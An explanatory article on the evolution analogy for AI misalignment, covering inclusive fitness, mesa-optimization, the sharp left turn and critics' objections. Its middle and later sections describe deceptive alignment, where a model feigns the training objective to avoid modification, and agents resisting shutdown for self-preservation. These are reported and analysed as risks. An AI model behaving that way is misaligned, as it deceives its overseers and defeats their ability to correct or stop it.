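# Natural selection and human evolution as an analogy for misaligned AI training

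## What does the evolution analogy say?

The evolution analogy compares natural selection, which produced humans, with the training of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes. Their descendants want food, sex, company, status and many other things, but hardly anyone tries to leave as many copies of their genes as possible, and many people use contraception. Writers on AI risk warn that an AI trained for one purpose may likewise come to pursue another. The comparison goes back to essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in 2007. A 2019 paper gave it a technical vocabulary, and in 2022 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, made it central to a forecast he called the "sharp left turn". Critics have since disputed nearly every part of the analogy.

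### Natural selection and inclusive genetic fitness

Natural selection works without a planner. *The concepts of fitness and selection in evolutionary biology* (Kimbrough, 1980) reconstructs Darwin's account of it as a conditional. If the members of an interbreeding group differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, not every member reproduces, and some of the inherited differences help their bearers survive and breed, then the group will change over time. Modern biologists put the same idea in terms of genes, saying that selection occurs when distinct genes reproduce at different rates for reasons other than chance. If lightning strikes one of two identical twins, that is chance rather than selection, because the twins have the same genes.

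Kimbrough compares four definitions of fitness and argues that under each one, fitness measures how intensely natural selection acts, so one can state the basic theory of evolution without using the word. Fitness is therefore a quantity that biologists calculate, and an animal can have high fitness without anything in its brain that represents fitness.

The analogy uses a version of fitness called inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting the copies its relatives carry as well as those in its own offspring. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton developed the idea in 1964. Relatives count because they share genes through common descent, and relatedness is the expected fraction shared. It is 1/2 for a child, who gets half of its genes from each parent. It is also 1/2 on average for a full sibling, and 1/4 for a sibling's child.

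Suppose an animal has one fewer child so that it can help its sibling raise three more young than the sibling otherwise would have. Weighting each of the young by its relatedness to the animal, the animal loses 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 and gains 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, so a gene that disposes animals to give such help will tend to spread. With two extra young, the gain would only equal the loss. Hamilton's general rule is that selection favours helping when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is the relatedness between the two. Here *rb* is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 and *c* is 1. Only the extra young count, because the sibling would have had its other children anyway.

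A childless aunt who helps raise her sister's children can therefore have fairly high IGF. Childlessness alone proves little, and the analogy also depends on what people are trying to do.

### What selection favoured and what the animal wants

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote, "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped past bearers to reproduce. Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* expands on their sentence, and its main example is the taste for sweet and fatty food. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce and people needed them. Those who liked sugar ate more of it and left more descendants, until the gene for liking it was universal. The trait that spread was a molecular sensor on the tongue, connected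 to the brain's reinforcement circuitry. It makes people who eat something sweet want more food of that kind, but nothing in the mechanism represents descendants or even calories.

While sugar was scarce, this made no practical difference. Today a scoop of ice cream holds more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors encountered, and people want it for the same reason as before, though overeating now tends to harm them. Their tastes do not adjust to correct this. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives the example of a person whose diet has too many calories and too few vitamins, who does not begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Sucralose, a sweetener with no energy in it, is the extreme case because it fully satisfies the drive without providing the benefit that once explained it.

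*Willpower, Human and Machine*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts simple organisms, in which selection fixed a particular response such as growing towards light, with later animals, in which it fixed drives and left the animal to work out how to satisfy them. Selection gave humans hunger rather than a fixed behaviour of opening the fridge for cheese, and a hungry person finds the fridge. Less flexible animals want the intermediate step for its own sake. According to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, squirrels hoard nuts because they want to hoard nuts, and may not know that hoarding leaves them food for later.

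Sex is the analogy's best-known example. In another essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines intelligent creatures that care purely about IGF. They would have sex only to reproduce and would see no point in sex with birth control, whereas humans invented condoms. Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) adds a reason why selection did not make IGF the goal from the start. The apes from which humans descend could not do the abstract reasoning that connects a meal or a mating to IGF, so selection could only produce drives that worked without it. Those drives remained after humans became able to reason this way.

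### Training, and situations that training did not cover

A modern AI system is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The weights start out random. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the network receives an input and gives an output, then training shifts each weight slightly according to whether that weight made the correct answer more or less probable, and this happens billions of times.

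The standard method for choosing the shifts is gradient descent, which nudges every parameter in the direction that improves the score. For example, a model with one parameter, *w*, might multiply its input by *w*. If the input is 2 and the correct answer is 6, the penalty, or loss, can be the squared error (2*w* − 6)². With *w* = 1, the model outputs 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss there is 4(2*w* − 6) = −16, so raising *w* will lower the loss. Gradient descent moves *w* against the slope by a small fraction of it. With a fraction of 0.1, *w* becomes 2.6, the model outputs 5.2, and the loss drops to 0.64.

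The score in such a process is the training objective. It may be a loss, as here, or a reward to be raised, such as points in a game or the approval of human raters. The objective acts on the network from outside, by determining which changes training makes. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) stresses that the objective plays no further part in what the network does once training stops. The paper distinguishes what a system has been optimized to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle but pursues no goal. Plants, on this account, carry out responses that natural selection has already settled, whereas humans do pursue goals, and a trained network might too.

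If a network pursues a goal, it can be impossible to tell from its training score whether that goal is the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn exactly the same reward, and gradient descent does not favor either. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first agent goes to the door, while the second goes just as skilfully to a red object. Redness was a proxy goal, one that matched the training objective during training but could diverge from it later. The new maze is an example of distribution shift, a change from the situations met in training to different ones.

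### The analogy in steps

With both halves in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Throughout human ancestry, natural selection favoured one thing, IGF.
2. It produced animals with drives, such as hunger, lust and a taste for sugar, that went together with IGF in the surroundings where those animals lived. It did not produce animals that aim at IGF.
3. While the surroundings stayed much the same, the drives led to behaviour that served IGF, and an observer could hardly have told the two apart.
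4. Humans then acquired general reasoning, and from it science and technology. They changed their own surroundings faster than selection could respond, and the drives came apart from IGF.
5. Humans now understand IGF and could take it up as their aim. Almost none do, and they would resist anyone who tried to make them.
6. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respect that matters: it keeps whatever scores well, and it does not write the objective into the system as a goal.
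7. Expect the same, then, of a trained AI. It will pursue proxy goals, and when it reaches situations far from its training, those goals will lead it away from what its makers wanted.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes points out that humans created the distribution shift in step 4 themselves. When other animals face a shift, it usually has an outside cause, such as a colder climate or a new predator. Byrnes expects an AI that can invent new technology to create its own shift too. A developer could test such a system thoroughly beforehand and still not have tested it in the world it goes on to create.

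Steps 1 to 5 are about biology, and step 6 applies them to machines. Somebody may accept all the facts about condoms and sugar and still deny that gradient descent is enough like natural selection for step 7 to follow. Defenders of step 7 usually reply that there are no other cases to draw on. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional debate between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the pessimist admits that gradient descent and natural selection differ, but says he returns to human evolution because it is the only example we have of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence. Hubinger and colleagues made a weaker claim for the comparison. They called it an evocative analogy and "to some extent" an existence proof, and they did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. An existence proof shows that something can happen, while step 7 is the stronger claim that we should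 expect it, which needs much more support.

### The goals claim and the abilities claim

People use the analogy to make one or both of two predictions. The goals claim is that trained systems acquire goals other than the training objective. The abilities claim is that their abilities rise suddenly, far beyond anything in training, but their good behaviour does not extend as far.

According to the goals claim, a system may score perfectly and still have the wrong goal. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which human technology stays frozen while selection runs on humans for a vastly longer time. The resulting humans might value inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) for its own sake. They might instead value something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible, and never think about IGF. Or they might have quite different long-term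 aims and pursue IGF deliberately to gain power for those aims. Selection could favour any of these people, but only the first kind would have adopted its criterion as their own goal. Carlsmith presents this as a loose prompt for intuition, and adds that it would be closer to machine learning if selection acted on whole brains instead of on the genomes that build them.

Soares is the main source of the abilities claim. He argues that humans could land on the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering because the skill came with general intelligence. Humans with machines also pulled sharply ahead of other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. Soares expects something similar of AI, but he doesn't expect its goals to keep pace. His reason is that many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons rest on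 a simple logical structure that holds everywhere, while nothing comparably strong draws a system's goals towards the ones its makers intend.

Someone can hold the goals claim without the abilities claim. If AI systems acquire proxy goals while their abilities grow at a modest pace, developers have some chance of noticing the mismatch in a weak system and correcting it before a strong one exists. A sudden rise in abilities would remove most of that chance, which is why Soares puts little weight on good behaviour in present systems. The abilities claim is less independent, because its second half, that good behaviour fails to follow the rise in abilities, needs something like the goals claim to be true. A system that really shared its makers' aims would presumably keep them as it grew more capable.

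Critics and defenders often argue about different claims, as Byrnes's review of the debate shows. Quintin Pope, a critic of the sharp left turn, argues that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they pass ideas to one another at a far higher rate, and that language models already take in ideas at something like the human rate, so AI will make no comparable leap. Even if this objection to the abilities claim is entirely right, it does not answer the goals claim, because people still have a sweet tooth. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace dispute the human evidence behind the goals claim, arguing that people have not gone extinct, that most still want children, and that their descendants may one day settle other worlds. Their objection does not address how abruptly an AI's abilities might grow.

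Even two people discussing only the goals claim can mean different things by it. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a written dialogue, Cannell considers humanity as a whole, which is very numerous for a great ape, and treats the failure of many individuals to reproduce as normal in any species. His opponent considers individual people, who could clearly have more descendants but choose not to. By the end, the opponent partly concedes, though for his own reasons. He no longer thinks it makes much sense to describe humans as misaligned with evolution, because evolution does not plan ahead and is not the sort of thing that has goals. He still holds that a process selected very hard for one thing and produced creatures that try to do another.

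## How did the analogy enter writing on AI safety, up to 2019?

The distinction between what selection favoured and what an animal wants comes from evolutionary psychology. Tooby and Cosmides drew it in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), and the LessWrong Wiki quotes their explanation that natural selection cannot directly "see" an individual organism in a specific situation and fit its behaviour to that situation. Selection acts only through who reproduced in the past, so an animal has mechanisms that worked well enough for its ancestors, even when it meets something they never met.

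### Yudkowsky's essays of 2007

Yudkowsky used their sentence about adaptation-executers as the epigraph of *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, published on 11 November 2007. The essay discusses the taste for sugar but is largely about tools. A toaster does not redesign itself when somebody crams a whole loaf into it, and a Phillips screwdriver does not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw. The purpose of turning screws was in the designer's mind, not in the screwdriver. Yudkowsky separates the screwdriver's cause, its shape, its consequences (which may include a cut hand) and the meanings its users give it, and points out that only the shape is in the screwdriver. Taste buds are similar, except that no designer had a purpose in mind for them.

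He also considers the compromise view that people today do whatever would have spread their genes in a hunter-gatherer society. He thinks this isn't quite right, because nobody asks what would have suited their ancestors, and much of modern life has no ancestral counterpart. Someone who deliberately aimed at IGF would never eat a cookie unless they were starving.

A chess program contains a number that stands for how good its position is, and it picks moves by that number, but an animal's brain contains no such number for its fitness. This difference is a reply to a possible objection that the essay's contrast confuses two levels of explanation. According to the objection, spreading genes is why animals behave as they do and carrying out adaptations is how they do it, much as a chess program pursues a win by executing instructions. The 2019 paper later based its definitions on the difference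 between a system that contains an objective and a system that merely behaves in a way that serves one.

Two days later, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why selection had not simply built creatures that want IGF. He granted that such a creature is possible in principle. It would not need separate drives for hunger and curiosity, as long as it knew that starving animals leave no young and that curious ancestors had left more descendants. But it would need a great deal of knowledge. Nobody had an explicit concept of IGF before the twentieth century, and biologists have only recently understood the full range of things that affect reproductive success. An agent that tried to maximize IGF without that knowledge would do badly, so selection would have had to build in the knowledge along with the goal.

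Over millions of years, selection had also built brains that learn from rewards. A useful reward signal is closely tied to behaviour and only distantly to reproduction. An animal that likes the taste of apples doesn't have to work out that sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat, which will carry it through winter so that it can mate in spring. When brains capable of general reasoning appeared, they began to reason about how to get the rewards they already had, which was a far smaller change than rebuilding the whole system around one goal.

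Yudkowsky compares this with what a human engineer would have done after inventing a creature that can reason. The engineer would have written the goal down explicitly and turned the old drives into ordinary facts, such as that fatty food usually helps. Selection could not rework a design in this way, which he gives as the main reason humans ended up with "a thousand shards of desire". In 2007 Yudkowsky was explaining humans, and neither essay mentions AI. Using them to forecast AI requires the further assumption that training a network is more like natural selection than like engineering.

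### Optimization daemons

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, drew the analogy with AI on 31 December 2003 in a message to SL4, a mailing list whose members discussed superhuman AI. Under the subject line '"friendly" humans?', he asked why we are not faithful servants of our genes. He observed that our genetic defences against parasitic ideas were breaking down, and that whole societies had fallen below replacement fertility as a result. Dai later republished the message as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*. By his account, it went mostly unnoticed, he forgot it himself, and MIRI probably reinvented the idea around 2016. He recalls hearing people discuss inner and outer alignment at a MIRI workshop and thinking that the idea was new.

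The reinvented idea was called "optimization daemons". Its main statement is *Optimization daemons* on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, many of them about AI alignment. The LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates that page to "probably" 2016. Arbital defines a daemon as an optimizer that arises when another process puts heavy optimization pressure on a system. Natural selection is the classic example, with humans as its daemons. Arbital's short account of humans already contains both the goals claim and the abilities claim: brains began to share ideas, their abilities rose very quickly, and their goals no longer reliably led to copying DNA.

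The outer optimizer in Arbital's scenario is usually an advanced AI and not a training process that people run. The worry is that such an AI, while optimizing some part of itself, could accidentally produce a daemon that takes it over, for instance one that wants to maximize something that used to go along with the amount of available computer memory. Arbital asks that at least one of the following hold wherever optimization takes place:

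- The pressure is too weak to produce a daemon, and people know this reliably.
- The space of possible solutions is too restricted to contain one. Arbital's example is a three-layer network without feedback loops and with fewer than a trillion neurons.
- The AI understands the problem well enough to avoid creating other reasoning systems.
- Any reasoning system it does create shares all of its goals and safety properties.

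Arbital also warns that although people turned out more humane than natural selection, this is no reason to expect a daemon inside an AI to be humane.

In February 2017 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, wrote two posts on the subject whose central examples did not come from biology. In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* she imagined an agent that wants a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets itself, or simulate an alien civilization and ask it for a design. The aliens might have good reason to supply a rocket that reaches Neptune, but still build in something that serves their own ends. Taylor argued that an ideal agent should not have this problem, since it could learn from whatever its subagents worked out. She qualified this in her second post, *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, where she expected even maximally efficient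 agents to contain some daemons and to spend some of their resources defending against them.

*Open question*, a post about whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can contain a daemon, moved the idea closer to trained systems. A daemon inside a circuit might reason at length about whether to make good predictions and conclude that it should. A circuit with that conclusion built in would be smaller and could never decide otherwise, so the smallest circuit may always be free of daemons. The post left the question open, and Hubinger and colleagues later offered a version of this idea as a speculative conjecture.

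### The vocabulary of 2019

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the word "daemon". They called the framework potentially misleading because the term came from discussions about humans and evolution and so carried anthropomorphic connotations. It can suggest a little creature living inside a machine. They warned against a similar misreading of their own term, "mesa-optimizer", which refers to the trained network itself when that network implements an optimization process, not to a subagent that emerges within it.

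They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that the system itself explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through settings of a network's weights, and a planning program qualifies because it searches through plans. The bottle cap and most image classifiers do not qualify, because they do no searching of their own. Since the definition concerns what goes on inside a system, you cannot tell for certain whether a system is an optimizer by watching its behaviour.

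In machine learning, gradient descent is the base optimizer, and the training objective is the base objective. If gradient descent finds a network that is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below" chosen as a counterpart to "meta". The mesa-objective is the objective that the network's own search uses. Programmers do not write it. It is whatever objective the base optimizer found that performed well in training. "Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes both objectives from the behavioral objective, which an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, so knowing a system's behavioral objective is not always useful.

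This gives two alignment problems. Outer alignment means closing the gap between what the programmers intend and the base objective, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Evolution had no programmers, so the analogy applies only to inner alignment.

The paper's toy example of inner misalignment is an agent trained in mazes with red doors. The paper calls the agent robustly aligned if it goes on to seek blue doors in a new maze. If it seeks red objects instead, it is pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the base objective only on the training data. A footnote adds that the agent might fail to generalize at all, which would be an ordinary and fairly obvious failure. The pseudo-aligned agent is more worrying because its skill in mazes carries over to the new maze but its objective doesn't. The example doesn't include estimates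 of how likely these outcomes are.

### What the paper claims about evolution

Hubinger and colleagues use biology as "an example to illustrate the base/mesa distinction in a different domain". To a first approximation, they write, evolution selects organisms for IGF in some environment. Because human brains run goal-directed searches, humans can do things that are entirely new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. Humans tend not to care explicitly about how common their alleles (variants of genes) become, so when they act in new ways for their own objectives, they can do very badly on evolution's objective. The paper gives a decision not to have children as "a possible example".

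In footnote 8, attached to the phrase "inclusive genetic fitness" in this passage, the paper calls the analogy evocative and only to some extent an existence proof. It says that the real situation with evolution is more complicated and that more careful arguments come later.

Retellings sometimes dropped the analogy's qualifications. When editors turned the wiki's daemon entry into the LessWrong Wiki's *Mesa-Optimization*, an early wording said that humans are "arguably" a mesa-optimizer that arose from natural selection. A later one said that humans are "therefore mesa-optimizers of natural selection". The editors also changed the source of the danger from an artificial general intelligence exerting optimization pressure to a base optimizer such as gradient descent. The concern thus shifted from what an advanced AI might do to itself to what ordinary training might produce, while evolution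 remained the standard example.

### The arguments offered in its place

Evolution comes up several times in the more careful arguments, but each would be just as strong or weak without it. Two of the mentions show how evolution differs from machine learning.

They first ask when training would produce an optimizer at all, and their main answer depends on how varied the environment is. Measure optimization power in bits, with one bit halving the number of remaining candidates, and give the base optimizer *P* bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning the network's responses directly. If the environment contains *N* kinds of situation and each calls for a completely different response, however, each kind gets only 1/*N* of the tuning. Alternatively the base optimizer can spend *f*(*x*) bits on producing a network that does *x* bits of search for itself at the moment of acting, and all of that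 search goes into the situation at hand. The total for each situation is

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

and the authors assume that training settles on the *x* that makes this largest.

Suppose, for illustration, that *P* = 10,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*². Adding one bit of search removes about 2*x*/*N* bits of tuning per situation, so the total is greatest when *x* = *N*/2. With 10 kinds of situation, the network does 5 bits of search out of a total of about 1,000. With 100 kinds, it does 50 out of 125. With 200, the base optimizer uses all its bits to build the ability to search, leaving none for tuning. In general, more variety favours mesa-optimizers. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls this a toy model with many questionable simplifying assumptions, one of which is that the number of bits needed to build a searcher does not depend on *N*. It gives the biological example of plants, which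 must have simple policies because evolution spreads its effort over so many situations, whereas animals with nervous systems can work out a response on the spot.

A second argument, based on compression, is that a base optimizer biased toward short programs might find a general procedure for getting through any maze, even if it trains on a single long one. Describing that procedure takes much less information than listing every turn through the long maze.

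Other considerations make mesa-optimizers less likely. A penalty on running time favours responses that training has worked out in advance. Gradient descent also moves in small steps, so it may never reach a mesa-optimizer if a half-built one scores badly. *Risks from Learned Optimization* also contrasts deep learning with evolution. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly. This "information funnel" favours compact brain designs, which may in turn favour mesa-optimizers. Deep learning selects the weights directly, so it has no such funnel. On this point, the human analogy makes mesa-optimizers look more likely than current training methods do.

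They next ask what objective a mesa-optimizer would have. Training chooses the parameters *θ* that maximize the expected base objective of the resulting policy, and that policy is whatever does best by the mesa-objective that *θ* encodes. The base optimizer scores only the policy, not the mesa-objective itself, so any mesa-objective that leads to the same behaviour in training will do equally well. Suppose a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else turns it on, and the reward is for the lamp being lit. A system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light will both press the button as often as they can.

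The paper describes several ways in which such a mismatch can look fine in training:

- A cleaning robot might maximize the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. It cleans well until it gets a chance to scatter the dust again and sweep it up once more.
- Another might maximize the dust in its vacuum cleaner, and do good work until it discovers the soil in a potted plant.
- A third might want as little matter as possible to exist and believe, wrongly, that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It would stop cleaning once it learned better.

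"Risks from Learned Optimization" also argues that proxy goals save computation. If training works out in advance which things tend to serve the base objective and makes those the goals, the system can use its computation to pursue them instead of rediscovering why they matter. The paper illustrates this with evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to reason that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later before it had any motive to avoid one. The paper also notes a second difference between evolution and machine learning. Early humans could not infer from their senses that DNA existed, so to be aligned with evolution they would have needed an inborn model of it, which would have been hard to specify. An AI that can read about its own training objective doesn't need such a model, so one of the reasons humans ended up with proxies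 is weaker in its case, though proxies would still save it computation.

Access to that information creates another problem, which *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls deceptive alignment. A mesa-optimizer might come to understand the base objective without adopting it, and then act as though it had adopted it so that training leaves its own objective alone. The paper gives an example on a three-by-three grid, where the base objective is to reach corner A and the mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can modify the agent only after each of the first two. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes and to B afterwards, it reaches B three times.

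The paper argues that three conditions are necessary for this to happen in a real system. The system's objective must extend beyond the next update to its parameters, the system must be able to model the objective that training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end at some point. The paper mentions evolution only briefly here, as evidence for the second condition. Humans learned by studying the world around them that natural selection had produced them, so a capable AI could presumably learn about its training in the same way.

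This work was theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues chose not to give concrete examples of mesa-optimization because they expected it mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and they called their own work "still only speculative". The closest machine learning research they could cite was work such as that of Wang and colleagues, who reported a network that had learned its own learning procedure. The arguments don't depend on evolution, but in 2019 the human brain was the only example Hubinger and colleagues had of one optimizer producing another with a visibly different objective.

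## How did it become a central argument in 2022?

Hubinger and colleagues had used human evolution to explain a distinction. In the summer of 2022, Yudkowsky and Soares used it to predict how alignment, the match between an AI's goals and what its makers want, would fail in a powerful AI.

### The leap from safe to dangerous situations

In *AGI Ruin*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022, Yudkowsky gave a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, will kill everyone. He would count it as a success if an AGI carried out one decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he worries that they will have to succeed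 on their first try at a dangerous level of ability, because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

The list's section on training begins with arguments that do not involve biology. Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot let an AI do lethal things, check whether anyone died and correct it afterwards. They have to train it while it is too weak to be dangerous and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to a stronger system. An AI would also have to generalise beyond its training to build nanotechnology, since nobody could pay for a million failed attempts. Yudkowsky adds that greater intelligence is itself a distribution shift, because a smarter system has options that a weaker one lacks, such as behaving well in order to deceive its programmers. If this deception appears about as early as the median alignment problem of superintelligence, he reasons, then around half of those problems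 will first appear even later.

In item 15 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue that a fast gain in ability may break many of the conditions that good behaviour depended on, all at roughly the same time. He puts the human "takeoff" at about 50,000 years, with farming some 40,000 years into it. The link between people's behaviour and inclusive genetic fitness survived farming. It broke much later, when contraception arrived in a burst of other new technology and people were reflecting on themselves more and taking more of their behaviour from culture. At 25 years to a generation, the whole period is 2,000 generations, the time since farming is 400, and a century of modern technology is four, which is too few for selection to respond much.

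Unlike the earlier items, this gives the argument a case in which the failure came late. Somebody who checked on humans 1,000 generations ago, and again 400 generations ago, would have seen behaviour that served IGF both times and might have concluded that it always would. The case is much less useful for estimating how late the failure would come in an AI, because the timing in humans depended on how slowly selection worked compared with culture.

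Yudkowsky expected readers to object that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck than evolution, a contrast Hubinger and colleagues had drawn when they wrote of an "information funnel". He answers that such readers rely on cases where outer optimization did not produce general intelligence, and give little weight to human evolution, "our one data point" where it did.

Yudkowsky makes the goals claim most plainly in item 16, where he says that training hard on an exact loss function does not put that function inside the AI as something it will keep pursuing in new surroundings. His evidence is that humans do not pursue IGF, which he calls "the only case we know about". He thinks this alone refutes every proposal that assumes a system trained on a simple concept will end up wanting exactly that concept. If natural selection counts as training, one counterexample is enough to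 show that training does not always have that result, but it does not establish what will happen with the next system. Yudkowsky says he sees deep theoretical reasons to expect the same outcome again, and he gives them a few items later.

### Wrong beliefs and wrong goals

Yudkowsky's main theoretical reason, in item 21 of *AGI Ruin*, is that training may not correct wrong goals the way it corrects false beliefs. Questions about what the world is like have something like a single answer, so a system with a false belief makes false predictions and does worse. In his phrase, reality "hits back". But many different goals are stable, meaning that an agent that holds one and thinks it over will keep it, and training cannot penalize a wrong goal that leads to good scores in every test case.

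Suppose the maze agent from the 2019 paper wrongly believes that a dead end leads to the door. It walks into the dead end and gets no reward, and gradient descent changes the weights that sent it there. But if its beliefs are accurate and it wants red things rather than doors, it gets full reward as long as every door is red, so gradient descent doesn't correct its goal.

Yudkowsky offers this to explain in the abstract why humans reached the Moon yet stopped serving IGF very well, even though selection had optimized their ancestors for IGF alone. He expects it to hold for any outer optimizer like natural selection or gradient descent. He concludes, "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far," a claim Soares would soon develop. Generalizing here means carrying over to situations unlike those in training. If the argument is correct, it would account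 for human evolution, which is a large and real case. But it does not use human evolution as a premise, and the maze agent illustrates it just as well.

Item 22 relies more on the human case. Yudkowsky holds that a fairly simple core structure explains why general intelligence works at all, and that alignment has no such core. He thinks gradient descent will not find an aligned goal more easily than selection could have found the goal of IGF. The implied comparison is that selection missed IGF even though it was a simple, exact target, and what people want from an AI is more complicated.

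The comparison is weaker than it looks, because selection could not easily have made animals want something that no animal had a concept of. A network that learns from human writing does acquire concepts of what people want, though it might still fail to make what people want its goal.

### The sharp left turn, step by step

Soares published his own post at most a few weeks later. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes interprets it as an elaboration of a point in Yudkowsky's list. Soares compares alignment to mastering an ordinary scientific field and does not think it is extraordinarily hard. He is pessimistic mainly because he sees almost nobody working on the central difficulty.

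He begins by guessing that at some point one team will have an AI whose abilities carry over so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, and threatens the whole world more or less alone. The AI could rewrite itself to become smarter, but it would not have to, since humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their minds.

Some people answer Soares that a government or other large body would already have a slightly weaker AI, good enough to stop any one system from taking control of the future. Soares replies that humans rose abruptly above other species in "the one real example of intelligence being developed we have to look at". He then lists three objections he usually hears: that natural selection was not optimizing intelligently, that humans may not have been so far above the evolutionary trend, and that the cause was the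 invention of culture, which AI cannot repeat because culture already exists. He does not answer them in the post, and writes that he is summarizing his view instead of arguing for it. Quintin Pope later built a detailed rebuttal on the third objection.

Soares's "central analogy" is that optimizing apes for inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) "doesn't make the resulting humans optimize ...". He thinks humans predictably kept their old motives even once they could reason about IGF. In his view, the good behaviour that observers had praised before the leap in abilities does not carry over when the abilities do.

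Soares's explanation is that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well". Just as balls released from different places on a valley's slopes roll to the same floor, many kinds of training lead to the same abilities, because those abilities all depend on the logic of accurate thinking. Soares thinks this is why natural selection could produce general intelligence without foresight. A system can do impressive things without going far down the valley. Humans are nowhere near perfectly rational, yet they are better than chimpanzees at an enormous number of skills.

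The well has a free parameter, however, which is what the system optimizes for. Soares gives no formula, but a standard one from decision theory makes the idea concrete. A planner chooses the action *a* that makes the sum

Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) · *U*(*o*)

largest, where the sum runs over possible outcomes *o*, *P*(*o* | *a*) is the planner's estimate of how likely each outcome is after that action, and *U*(*o*) is how much it wants that outcome. Put the maze agent at a fork. The left passage leads to a blue door with probability 0.9, and the right passage leads to a red ball with probability 0.8. An agent that gives the door a value of 1 and the ball 0 scores left at 0.9 and right at 0, so it goes left. An agent with the values reversed scores them at 0 and 0.8 and goes right. If either agent had wrongly put the chance of the blue door at 0.3, experience would push its estimate towards 0.9. The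 same experience gives neither agent a reason to change *U*.

Soares observes that smarter people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but they don't want to rewire their brains to stop enjoying good meals and eat only as much as inclusive genetic fitness requires. The human case is direct evidence that a mind can get much better at reasoning without that reasoning drawing it towards the objective that shaped it.

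The last step is that growing abilities damage earlier safety training. A system with almost any goal will do better at it if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead", and reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without actively trying to get shut down. He compares training such an agent to teaching a system arithmetic and then insisting that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The exception may hold on the training problems but will probably fail on new ones. Soares likewise expects a general pressure towards survival to override the separate habits that developers have trained in. This step depends on the AI becoming a fairly coherent pursuer of goals, not on the evolution analogy.

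### Disputes over the attractor

Readers challenged that assumption in the comments under Soares's post. One agreed that accurate thinking and coherent pursuit of goals both have a logical structure, but asked why an AI should not learn the first well before the second. The commenter compared the assumption to an argument someone could have made before the industrial revolution: matter and energy are fundamentally the same, and people will soon command superhuman amounts of energy, so they will soon create superhuman amounts of matter. The premise is true, but the energy needed to make even a human-sized pile of matter is far beyond us. If scientific skill is likewise much easier to learn than coherent goals, developers might get very capable systems that do not resist shutdown.

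Another commenter doubted that goals lack an attractor. A system trained on a complicated reward would acquire many partly conflicting values, each active in different situations. It would have to weigh them against one another and look for cases where a proposed compromise went badly wrong. This process resembles moral philosophy, and the commenter suspected that it was a stronger attractor than capabilities. A defender of Soares agreed that human values have their own basin of attraction, but compared it to a teacup and the basin for capabilities to the Grand Canyon. Neither side had measurements, so the exchange settles little about the sizes of the two basins.

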